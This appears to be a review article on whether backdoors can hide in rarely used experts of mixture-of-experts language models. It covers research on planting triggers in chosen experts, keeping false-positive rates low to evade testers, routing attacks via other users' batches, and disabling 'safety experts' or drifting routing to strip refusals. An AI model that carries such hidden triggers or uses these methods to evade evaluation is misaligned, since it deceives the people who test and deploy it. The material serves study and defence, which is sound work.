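# Backdoors and hidden behaviours in rarely activated parts of sparse AI models

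## Sparse models, backdoors and the argument that joins them

A sparse AI model is a neural network that runs only some of its parts on each input. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Engineers developed sparse models to get more capacity from the same amount of computation, while security researchers studied backdoors mostly in models that run in full on every input. The two subjects are connected by the worry that, if most of a model is inactive at any given moment, a harmful behaviour might sit in a part that testers rarely activate.

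*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) presents a backdoor attack on sparse language models and describes their selective use of parts as a "new and underexplored vulnerability". Backdoors are also a commercial concern because many companies run models that somebody else trained and published. Nathan Lambert, a researcher cited by the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that many firms worry that the output of Chinese open models has been compromised. According to the newsletter, current techniques cannot rule this out without access to the training data, though Lambert thinks the models are probably safe.

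### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the usual design, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A dense model uses all its parameters, or weights (the numbers set by training), for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the k experts with the highest scores process that token.

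Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, a paper on planting backdoors in chosen experts, write the output of such a layer as

$$h(q) = h_{\text{shared}}(q) + \sum_{i \in I_k(q)} \alpha_i(q)\, E_i(q)$$

where q is the token's vector, I_k(q) is the set of k experts that the router picked, E_i(q) is what expert i computes from q, and α_i(q) is the weight that the router gives to expert i. The first term comes from shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router does. Some models have none, and then the term is zero.

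Suppose a layer has four experts, k = 2 and no shared experts, and the router scores the experts 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0 for a token. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares of 0.61, 0.14, 0.22 and 0.03, which add up to one. The router keeps only experts 1 and 3. Many models, though not all, then rescale the two remaining shares so that they again add up to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 computes the vector (1, 0) and expert 3 computes (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (0.73, 0.54).

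Experts 2 and 4 contributed nothing to this token's output. Somebody could overwrite expert 4's weights with random or malicious values, and the layer would still output (0.73, 0.54) for this token. A token with a different vector gets different scores, and expert 4 may score highest for it.

The formula also limits how much a tampered expert can change the layer's output when it runs. If someone alters expert 3, which has a weight of 0.27, so that its output shifts by some amount, the layer's output shifts by only 0.27 times that amount. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the direct effect of altering a set of experts is at most the largest single alteration multiplied by the total weight the router gives the set. A large weight allows a large effect but doesn't guarantee that the model will produce any particular output. The bound covers one layer and one token, and doesn't account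 for attention in later layers, which carries a changed token's influence to its neighbours.

### Load balancing, and how much of a model is idle

Without correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, while the others take up memory without benefit. Developers therefore try to make the router use experts more evenly. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes two families of method. The older one adds a penalty for uneven use to the training objective. The newer one adds a bias to each expert's score and adjusts it during training as the expert's load changes. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses the second method in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the original scores still set the weights in the sum. DeepSeek keeps separate biases for text and image tokens, because the total load can be even while the load for either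 kind is uneven. It also retains a small penalty against extreme imbalance within a single sequence. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, uses a method that *Kimi K3* (2026) calls Quantile Balancing, which derives the allocation of experts directly from the distribution of router scores.

Not every sparse layer uses a learned router, either. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the first few layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models assign experts using a fixed mathematical function of the token's identity, so the same token always goes to the same experts.

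The leading open-weight models of late 2026, which anyone can download, are very sparse. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks first in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it should have the same layout. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers, only one of which is dense. Each of the others has 896 experts, of which the router selects 16 per token, plus 2 shared experts. On any one token, 880 of the 896 experts in a layer are therefore idle, or 98 per cent. About 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active, a little under 4 per cent. The active share of parameters is higher than the active share of experts because attention and the shared experts always run.

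DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 1 shared expert and 384 routed experts in each of its 40 layers, and selects 6 of the routed ones. Its main network holds 552 billion parameters. It uses 16 billion of them per token when generating text and 8 billion when processing a prompt, because most prompt tokens skip the bulk of the computation in the upper half of the layers. Another 196 billion parameters are in a separate memory, which the model also uses sparsely. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that is a little less sparse, with 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters active, or about 5 per cent. The active share is between roughly 3 and 6.5 per cent for all of the first dozen entries in the Artificial Analysis comparison.

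An expert that is idle on nearly every token can still run many times. Its usage rate is the share of tokens, in a stated set of texts, for which the router picks it. Because the router picks k experts for each token, the usage rates in a layer must add up to k. If usage were perfectly balanced, each routed expert in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would have a rate of 6/384, or 1.6 per cent, and would run about 15,600 times on a test set of a million tokens. Usage in real models is less even, and how uneven it is depends on the texts and on how "rarely" is defined.

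### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

An attacker can tamper with a published model's weights or with the code that runs them. Researchers at Microsoft treat malicious code as the familiar case, which malware scanners address. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because the file contains only numbers and the model has, in effect, learned a conditional rule. For example, a coding assistant might write secure code until a prompt mentions a particular customer, and then start leaving security holes.

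The trigger can be a word, a phrase or a more general condition such as a topic or a date. Microsoft calls any backdoored model a "sleeper agent". The term is more useful if it covers only models that behave well until a trigger appears and then behave harmfully, because many backdoors in the research literature just make a model label a hostile film review "positive".

Someone who plants a backdoor wants it to work and wants the model to seem normal when the trigger is absent. Researchers usually measure how well the backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If the behaviour appears on 190 of 200 prompts containing the trigger, the rate is 95 per cent. To check that the model otherwise seems normal, they measure clean performance, its scores on ordinary tasks without the trigger, which should stay close to those of an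 untampered model.

*Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adds a third measure, the false positive rate, which is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the planted behaviour. A low rate is important for concealment. At 0.1 per cent, the behaviour would appear about ten times in 10,000 ordinary test prompts, and an attentive tester might notice.

Only someone who has the trigger can compute an attack success rate. A company that downloads a model and tests it sees clean performance, which the attacker took care to preserve.

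### Who could plant one

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker is a redistributor, someone who downloads a clean checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights), alters it and uploads the result as a harmless or improved version. The redistributor can read and change every weight but had no influence on the original training and has no control over the model once others run it. This scenario is plausible, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that identified a probable backdoor in a model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing weights. Because the original release still exists, the defender can compare the suspect checkpoint with a trusted reference, a checkpoint known to be clean.

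Someone who poisons training data has much less access. They add bad examples to material that a developer will later collect and train on, but they never edit the weights. They can choose the trigger and the behaviour but cannot directly choose which experts learn them. If the behaviour ends up concentrated in a few experts, that is a result of the training process.

An insider at the developer could have the powers of both, along with access to the router and the training procedure. An insider can also act before the first public release, leaving no clean public version for comparison. Only earlier internal checkpoints could then serve that purpose, and the insider may have had access to those too.

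### The argument in four premises

The worry about idle experts consists of a series of claims, which need to be considered separately because evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

1. A sparse model has parts that ordinary evaluation seldom exercises.
2. Harmful behaviour can come to sit in those parts, and someone can call it up on demand.
3. The rare use of those parts is what hides the behaviour.
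4. Exercising or inspecting those parts would therefore expose it.

The first premise can be checked by counting. Someone has to choose a model, a set of test texts and a threshold for "seldom", then record which experts the router selects. If every expert runs many thousands of times in an ordinary evaluation, as perfect load balancing would imply, the premise is false for that model. Another form of it might still hold, because an evaluation can use every expert and miss most combinations of them. A single layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can pick any of about 4.3 trillion different sets of six experts.

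Premise 2 combines a claim about location with a claim about control. The location claim can be tested by restoring the original weights in the suspect experts while keeping every other change. If the planted behaviour persists, it was not located only in those experts. The control claim requires that a trigger can steer the router to the right experts reliably enough for a high attack success rate. A behaviour that appears only occasionally, when the router happens to select those experts, would not count. The wording "come to sit" is deliberately broad enough to include behaviour that ordinary training puts there as well as behaviour an attacker chooses to put there.

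The third premise is causal, but a backdoor might escape notice simply because testers never happen to supply the trigger, however busy the surrounding parts are. Dense models can help separate the two explanations because they have no idle experts. If backdoors in dense models pass ordinary tests just as easily, then a backdoor does not need to be in a rarely used part to stay hidden. A more direct experiment would plant the same behaviour, with the same trigger, once in busy experts and once in idle ones. If premise 3 is correct, testers should catch the behaviour more often in the busy experts.

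Premise 4 is the practical one, because a defender can use it to decide where to direct effort. It covers both exercising experts and inspecting them, and either half could fail separately. Exercising an expert runs it but does not necessarily supply the trigger, so that half is false if a tester can push a hundred thousand ordinary tokens through a compromised expert and see nothing odd. Inspection fails if no available method can distinguish a tampered expert's weights from those of an untampered one. The word "therefore" adds the claim that exposure follows from rare use having hidden the backdoor. A defender who compares a suspect checkpoint with a trusted reference might find an altered expert however often it is used, and that success would not be evidence for or against premise 3.

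## What it means for a part of a model to be rarely activated

The first premise is that ordinary evaluation seldom exercises some parts of a sparse model. Such a part could be an expert that is seldom used. It could also be a route that few tokens take, where a route is the sequence of experts chosen for a token across all the layers. Or it could be a dormant neuron, a single unit whose suppression barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. Writers use "rarely activated" and "dormant" loosely for all three, but a model can have billions of rare routes without having a single rare expert.

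### Usage rates depend on the texts

Let D be a set of texts with |D| tokens, and let q_t be the vector of token t when it reaches a given layer. The usage rate of expert i in that layer is

$$u_i(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{t \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, i \in I_k(q_t) \,\right]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the router picks expert i for token t, and 0 otherwise. With N experts in the layer, the average rate is k/N. This uniform share is the obvious yardstick, and *MoE Lens* (2026) plots each expert's usage against it. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, list the dimensions of six open models, from which the last two columns below follow.

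| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Uniform share | Possible sets of k experts in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 28 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 4.4 billion |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 28 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 75 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | 1.4 trillion |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 6.25% | 1.4 trillion |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 410 trillion |

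The share of experts active for each token keeps falling. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a fall from 6.25 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B to about 2.1 per cent in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, counting the latter's one shared expert. Kimi K3 activates 16 of its 896 routed experts, so each would receive 1.8 per cent of tokens if the load were spread evenly. A fixed threshold for "rare" therefore doesn't carry over from one model to another. A threshold of 5 per cent of tokens would class no experts as rare in a perfectly balanced Mixtral, but every routed expert as rare in a perfectly balanced Kimi K3.

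Whether an expert counts as rarely activated can depend even more on the choice of texts than on the threshold. In the BADMOE paper, Wang and colleagues measured how often OLMoE used its experts on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and on SAMSum, a set of chat dialogues to summarise. On Alpaca, the router picked expert 27 for 4.46 per cent of tokens, which ranked it 55th of 64. On SAMSum, it picked expert 27 for 72.29 per cent of tokens, more than any other expert. Expert 10 rose from 35th, at 9.91 per cent, to second, at 55.49 per cent. The researchers looked for a pair of experts with this pattern, so the example shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are.

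An expert's usage rate on a mixed test set is the average of its rates on the component datasets, weighted by their token counts. If a share w of the tokens comes from SAMSum and the rest from Alpaca, expert 27's rate is 0.0446(1 − w) + 0.7229w. This reaches the uniform share of 12.5 per cent when w is about 0.12. Adding a modest amount of dialogue to an instruction benchmark would therefore raise one of the layer's least used experts to average use.

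The first version of the BADMOE paper called the experts it attacked "dormant" and said they "remain inactive during standard inference". The current version calls them "task-underutilized", and Wang and colleagues now state that the attack does not need experts that are underused globally. This is a much weaker claim about concealment. An expert that was inactive in all standard use would go unnoticed in any ordinary test, whereas a task-underutilized expert may be among the most used when the model is tested on a different task.

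Calling the altered experts "inactive" was too strong, even for the task under attack. In Mixtral, the two experts that the researchers altered for one task ran on 20 and 22 per cent of the tokens in 500 ordinary prompts, slightly below the 25 per cent expected if all experts were used equally. Mixtral has little room for a rarely used expert because each layer has only eight experts and uses two of them for each token. The equivalent pair in DeepSeek-MoE ran on about 3 per cent of tokens each. The rates were really low only in OLMoE, at 1.9 and 0.3 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent under equal use.

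*Awakening Dormant Experts*, a paper about factual errors, uses "dormant" in yet another sense, for experts that the router scores too low on particular tokens even though they are causally important on other inputs. Such an expert does not necessarily have a low usage rate.

Language affects which experts a model uses, much as task does. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares expert use in English with that in other languages and subject areas. In one example layer, three experts were used far more on Swahili than on English, while most of the others were used slightly less. Nearly every combination of model, layer and language showed this pattern. In GPT-OSS-20B, the same method identified 63 experts for multilingual text and 9 for mathematics, with no overlap. A tester who works only in English could easily record low activation rates for experts that Swahili text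 activates often.

### How evenly trained models use their experts

Load balancing counteracts neglect, but only on average over the training mixture. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, write the penalty that the older balancing method uses as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router gives to that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Take four experts, one pick per token and α = 1. Perfectly even use gives 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1, while sending every token to one expert with certainty gives 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. Training pushes the value down and so spreads the load.

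However, code and prose tokens count equally in the sum. If half the tokens in a batch are code, two experts could process all the code and the other two all the prose, and the penalty would still be 1. Load balancing can therefore keep all four experts in use during training and still leave two of them unused on a test set that contains only code or only prose.

*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Chen and Yao, 2026) reports which experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B used over 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 tokens of code. If use had been perfectly even, each expert would have run about 15,600 times on each set. No layer had more than one expert that never ran, and the median layer had none. In the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the median layer had one unused expert out of 512. Nearly all the experts in these two models ran even in a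 sample this small, so premise 1 fails for them if "seldom" means "never or hardly ever".

Usage was still far from even. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, is 0 when all experts are used equally and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all the use. In the smaller model it was 0.58 on Wikipedia text and 0.49 on code. On Wikipedia text, the most-used half of the experts received 88.8 per cent of the routing, and the other 128 received 11.2 per cent. Each of those 128 ran on an average of about 0.7 per cent of tokens, or some 3,500 of the half-million.

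Experts that were little used on one kind of text were often busy on the other. Chen and Yao compared the 64 busiest experts per layer on Wikipedia text with the 64 busiest on code. The two sets shared between 10 and 11 experts, fewer than the 16 expected by chance, and the difference grew with depth. Keeping only the half of the experts busiest on Wikipedia text would cover 38 per cent of the routing on code, whereas keeping the half busiest on code would cover 81 per cent.

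These data show no sign of a special class of experts that are quiet on everything, though two kinds of text are too few to be sure. Of the 256 experts, 58 were in the quieter half for both kinds of text, compared with about 64 expected if the halves were drawn at random. The occasional expert that never ran might be useless, or it might run on text that wasn't tested, such as Swahili.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the BADMOE researchers, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They examined OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with questions sorted into nine subject areas. In the layers they examined most closely, a "standing committee" of two to five experts took up to 70.5 per cent of the routing weight and stayed much the same across subjects. Their Gini coefficients are 0.90, 0.92 and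 0.95. If these described usage, most experts in the three models would be close to idle and premise 1 would look strong.

The reported Gini coefficients describe the router's full set of probabilities before it picks the top k, not how often each expert is used. A usage rate cannot exceed 1, so usage is most uneven when k of the N experts run on every token and the rest never run, which gives a Gini coefficient of 1 − k/N. That maximum is 0.875 for OLMoE, 0.906 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.938 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and all three reported values are above it. The study also took the probabilities only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts tend to end in the same few words whatever the subject, which could by itself make the routing look alike across subjects, although the study includes a supplementary analysis of ordinary web text.

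Other data suggest that the last token may be unusual, or that newer models differ. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the eight top-scoring experts received only 18 per cent of the router's probability, averaged over all tokens in Wikipedia text, so no five experts could have received half of it on average.

A milder version of the finding is still plausible. *XPERT* (2026) plots how often OLMoE uses each expert on code, instructions and scientific papers. Some experts, such as 0, 21 and 40 in the first layer, are used heavily on all three. Since the usage rates in a layer have a fixed total, heavy use of these experts lowers the rates of the others without making them idle.

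### Idle neurons in busy experts

An expert can run while most of its neurons contribute little. Each expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 512 neurons in its middle layer, and not all of them contribute to every token it processes. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) plots the activations of individual neurons inside the selected experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and the vast majority are close to zero. We therefore can't infer much from an expert's usage rate of 72 per cent about how often any particular neuron in it has an effect.

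Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measure neurons directly. They give neuron n in expert e an importance score on a set of texts D,

$$I_n(D) = \lVert w_n \rVert \sqrt{\sum_{t \in D} \left( p_e(t)\, a_n(t) \right)^2}$$

where a_n(t) is the neuron's activation on token t, p_e(t) is the weight that the router gives the expert (zero if it does not pick it), and ‖w_n‖ is the length of the vector through which the neuron affects the output. In six models they took the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind, for example two sets of medical questions, shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons on average. Samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent, and chance would give about 6.

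The neurons for one domain were concentrated in certain experts, and the router favoured those experts for inputs from that domain. But the same experts also processed other domains, using other neurons. A test set of prose can therefore activate an expert often while rarely activating the neurons in it that matter for code.

A neuron can also score low either because it contributes little whenever its expert runs, or because the router rarely picks that expert, even if the neuron contributes a great deal when it runs. Researchers identify dormant neurons in dense models by suppressing a neuron and measuring the average change in predictions. In a sparse model, this method would not distinguish between the two causes either.

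### Nearly every route is rare

The number of possible routes through a model grows very quickly with the number of layers. Each Mixtral layer sends a token to one of 28 possible pairs of experts, so there are 28³², or about 2 × 10⁴⁶, possible routes through all 32 layers. OLMoE has only 16 layers, but each has 4.4 billion possible sets of eight experts, which makes about 10¹⁵⁴ routes. No test set could cover more than a negligible fraction of either model's routes.

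In practice, models might use only a few of these routes. Gu and colleagues studied this in a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. They defined a route by only the top-scoring expert in each layer, which still leaves 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, possible routes. They concluded that tokens gather on a small fraction of these and that common routes have recognisable linguistic roles. Some mostly carry punctuation, for example, and others carry people's names or verbs of speech.

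The paper's appendix reports that the 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different routes. This is more informative than "a small fraction", because 7.18 million tokens can take at most 7.18 million of the 10²⁹ possible routes, which is a minute fraction however varied their routes are. If s million routes were taken by exactly one token each, every other route was taken by at least two, so s + 2(6.26 − s) is at most 7.18, and s is at least about 5.3. At least about three quarters of the tokens therefore took a route that no other token in the sample took. Counting all four experts that the model picks in each layer, instead of only the top one, could only make the routes more varied.

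Much of this variety may not matter to the model's performance. Gu and colleagues also trained a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router. After a short initial period, they identified its most frequent routes and allowed only those for the rest of training. With 500 routes, the variant averaged 48.9 per cent on a set of benchmarks, about the same as the 48.7 per cent it averaged with no restriction. With 10 routes, it averaged 46.2 per cent. Many rare routes could be slight variations on common ones, differing in a layer or two where the router's scores were close.

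The choice of experts still matters a good deal. When Chen and Yao made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pick eight experts at random for each token, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) rose from 6.6 to 117 on Wikipedia text. Tian and colleagues examined 18 layers across six models and found that, in every layer, the sets of experts that routers pick match a token's vector better than other sets with similar loads.

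Premise 1 is therefore true of routes in any large sparse model, but this is of little use to a tester. If most tokens in ordinary text take a route the tester has never seen, an unfamiliar route is no reason for suspicion.

### When the same text takes a different route

In some systems, the route depends on other users' inputs as well as on the text and the model's weights. Servers process inputs in batches, and some designs limit how many tokens each expert can process from a batch. The limit is usually kCT/N, where k is the number of experts chosen per token, T is the number of tokens in the batch, N is the number of experts, and C is a factor that allows a margin above the even share, kT/N. Once an expert is full, further tokens either skip it or go to another expert. One user's text can therefore change which experts process another user's text.

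In *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024) demonstrated the effect in a deliberately artificial setting. They modified Mixtral so that each expert accepted at most 38 of the 96 tokens in a batch, where an even split would give each expert 24. One input asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the researchers chose the other inputs to fill an expert that it needed. The model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The attack failed when the limit was half the batch or more. Mixtral as released has no such limit, so it was never vulnerable to this attack.

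Batch-dependent routing has since returned as a way to make serving faster. A server has to load every expert that any token in the batch needs, which *XShare* (2026) reports can be 62 per cent of all experts for a batch of 32 and 95 per cent for a batch of 64. Loading them takes time, so researchers have proposed routers that make tokens in the same batch share experts. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) guarantees each token its own top few choices regardless of the batch and economises on the others. *BASE* (2026) limits the number of experts loaded for the whole batch and picks the set that changes the layer's output least. These proposals do not establish that any large provider routes this way, but they do mean that a model whose weights a tester has examined can be run later with a router that behaves differently.

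Small numerical differences can change which experts process a token. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for further training of language models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 when the model generates text but to experts 2 and 8 when the training program processes the same text with the same weights. The two programs round numbers differently, which can change the choice in any layer when experts have nearly equal scores. This discrepancy can make training collapse. To prevent this, Miles records the experts chosen during generation and reuses those choices in training, a method from *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). The fixed-assignment layers of DeepSeek-V4 avoid the problem because the token's identity alone determines its experts.

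Close routing decisions matter most for an expert whose score is usually just too low for the router to select it. Its usage rate could be somewhat higher or lower on the tester's machine than on the server where people use the model, so a tester who needs the rates in deployment has to record the router's choices on that server.

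## Whether behaviours gather in a few experts without an attacker

Premise 2 could be true without an attacker if ordinary training put harmful behaviour into a few experts. Most research on this possibility concerns refusal. After a language model learns to predict text well, developers train it further to decline requests for help with, say, fraud or weapons. If this training affected only a few experts, the model's safety would depend heavily on whether the router picks them.

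### Comparing harmful and harmless prompts

Researchers usually look for such experts by running a model on a set of harmful prompts H and a set of harmless prompts B, then subtracting one usage rate from the other:

$$d_i = u_i(H) - u_i(B)$$

An expert with a large positive difference runs more often on harmful requests, and several papers call it a "safety expert". However, harmful prompts tend to differ from harmless ones in subject and wording. Suppose an expert runs on 40 per cent of tokens in chemistry questions and 10 per cent of other tokens, whatever the user intends. If chemistry makes up 30 per cent of the harmful set and 5 per cent of the harmless set, the expert runs on 19 per cent of tokens in the harmful set and 11.5 per cent in the harmless set. That difference makes it look like a safety expert, although its usage depends only on whether the question is about chemistry.

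*RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much routing differs between sets of prompts. The divergence is 0 when the router's probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It was 0.52 between coding requests and harmful requests. It was 0.41 between coding requests and requests to translate sentences from a Cherokee–English collection, even though both sets were harmless.

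They then wrote a harmless partner for each of a group of harmful prompts, keeping the subject and sentence structure as similar as they could. For example, they paired a request for instructions on stealing someone's identity with a request for instructions on getting a legal identity. The divergence within these pairs was 0.10, compared with 0.24 between randomly paired harmful prompts and 0.23 between randomly paired harmless ones. Intent therefore changed the routing much less than subject did. Some of the 0.10 may also be due to subject, because some pairs were only loosely matched. One paired a prompt about interfering in a marriage with a prompt about courtship.

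Prompt format is another possible confound. Zhou and colleagues compared the individual neurons important for multiple-choice questions with those important for free-text questions on the same content. The two sets overlapped by 35 per cent on average, compared with 61 to 67 per cent for two samples in the same format. A comparison of harmful commands with harmless exam questions could therefore find differences caused by format rather than harm.

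### Evidence from individual models

The main evidence that refusal is concentrated in a few experts comes from *SAFEx* (2025). It compares the experts that run most often on plainly worded harmful requests with those that run most often on jailbreaks, versions of the same requests altered to get past refusal. *SAFEx* interprets experts that run often on both as detectors of harmful content, and experts that run often only on the plain versions as controllers of refusal. To test the second group, it prevents the router from picking those experts and counts how often the model still refuses.

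| Model | Experts disabled | Routed experts in the model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Disabling fewer than 1 per cent of the experts removed roughly a quarter of the refusals in each model. This is a large effect for so few experts, but most refusals remained, so refusal cannot be located only in those experts.

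It is also unclear how specific these experts are to refusal. The rule for choosing them doesn't subtract their use on harmless prompts, and expert use was similar on harmless and plain harmful prompts. Some of the chosen experts could be general-purpose ones whose loss disrupts many kinds of answer. The main comparison doesn't include a control that disables equally active experts from outside the group.

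Simple classifiers trained on the output of each supposed detector expert separated harmful from harmless prompts better than classifiers trained on randomly chosen nearby experts. The detectors' outputs therefore contain information about harm, although the model may not use it when deciding whether to refuse.

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026), a small study, found little sign of dedicated experts. It compared routing on ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. Covering 80 per cent of the routing took 174 of the model's 256 experts on harmful prompts and 176 on harmless ones. Siddiky also disabled the five experts most skewed towards harmless prompts, and refusals fell from 24 to 14 on 100 harmful prompts. In a second comparison, with experts chosen by another measure, refusals fell from 34 to 22. But the unaltered model's refusals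 differed by ten between the two comparisons, which is as large as the first drop.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and recorded the router's first choice of expert in each layer for the last five tokens of each prompt. They then calculated the entropy of the differences between the two sets, which is low when a few experts account for most of the difference. Without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message), the entropy was 1.42 in GPT-OSS-20B, 1.66 in OLMoE and 3.17 in Mixtral, so the differences were clearly more concentrated in the first two models.

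Marbut and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's differences are spread out because it has a few large experts. Each has 176 million parameters, compared with 6.3 million in OLMoE. A large expert that receives a big share of tokens has to process many kinds of input, so it can specialise less.

Much of the contrast disappears when the count includes every expert the router picks. The entropies are then 2.20 for GPT-OSS-20B, 2.80 for OLMoE and 3.15 for Mixtral. With the longer of the two safety-related system prompts tested, OLMoE and Mixtral both have an entropy of 3.15. Counting only first choices can mislead because the router may give them barely more weight than its other picks. In GPT-OSS-20B, the first expert has on average only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth.

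Marbut and colleagues also tested whether experts with large routing differences are useful for controlling refusal. They used steering, which suppresses refusal by taking a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and subtracting it from the model's vectors. They calculated directions from the outputs of single experts and tried them on 25 harmful prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B, directions from experts with large routing differences led the model to answer 32 per cent of the prompts on average, compared with 12 per cent for randomly chosen experts. The figures were 27 and 28 per cent in OLMoE, and 25 and 23 per cent in Mixtral. When they added a safety-related system prompt, directions from random experts worked better in Mixtral. A large routing difference therefore identified experts that matter for refusal in only one of the three models.

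### How fine-tuning changes the routing

Users often train a finished model further on their own data. This is called fine-tuning, and it can weaken refusal even when nobody intends it to. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, attribute part of the damage to "safety routing drift", which they define for a harmful prompt x in a given layer as

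$$\text{drift}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(x) \ln \frac{p_i(x)}{p'_i(x)}$$

where p_i(x) is the probability that the router gives expert i before fine-tuning and p′_i(x) is the probability afterwards. If a router gave two experts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 before fine-tuning and 0.5 each afterwards, the drift would be about 0.08.

Kim and colleagues tracked drift in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Drift and the share of unsafe answers both grew during fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and grew much more when the training data included harmful examples. The two were strongly correlated, but quantities that both grow during training will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

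Limiting the drift is a better test of cause, and Kim and colleagues did this by adding a penalty for it during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on data with harmful examples raised OLMoE's share of unsafe answers from 0 to 62 per cent without the penalty, but only to 5 per cent with it. In five larger models, the share was 67 to 84 per cent without the penalty and 2 to 8 per cent with it.

These results suggest, but do not establish, that refusal depends on the router picking the right experts. In these runs, Kim and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention steps and left the weights of the routers and experts unchanged. The routing drifted because attention was passing different vectors to the router, so the penalty could restore the routing only by making those vectors more like the original ones. The experts receive the same vectors, so the model may have gone on refusing because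 the same experts ran, because they received familiar inputs, or both. In a separate run on OLMoE, the researchers trained all the weights, and the penalty reduced unsafe answers from 58 to 2 per cent. That run is somewhat stronger evidence for the role of routing, since training could adjust the router directly.

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suspected that safety training could succeed by sending jailbreak prompts to different experts, without correcting the experts that had produced the harmful answers. To test this, they fine-tuned all the weights of OLMoE until 99 to 100 per cent of its answers to three kinds of jailbreak were harmless. When they then made the fine-tuned model use the original model's choice of experts while it processed each prompt, the share of harmless answers fell to between 54 and 61 per cent.

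The original model had given harmless answers to between 10 and 47 per cent of the same jailbreaks, so roughly a quarter to a half of the improvement survived, which means fine-tuning had changed more than the routing. Some of the fall may also come from pairing retrained experts with routing that no longer suits them. Liang and colleagues' own method, which retrains selected experts and keeps the routing close to a safe pattern, lost only 4 to 6 percentage points in the same test. But its routing had moved only a ninth to a fifth as far from the original, so restoring the original routing was a much milder test for it.

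### Refusal in the routing or inside the experts

Researchers disagree about how routing is involved in refusal. Some think the router sends harmful requests to experts that specialise in refusing them. Others think the router chooses experts mainly by subject, and those experts compute a refusal when the request is harmful.

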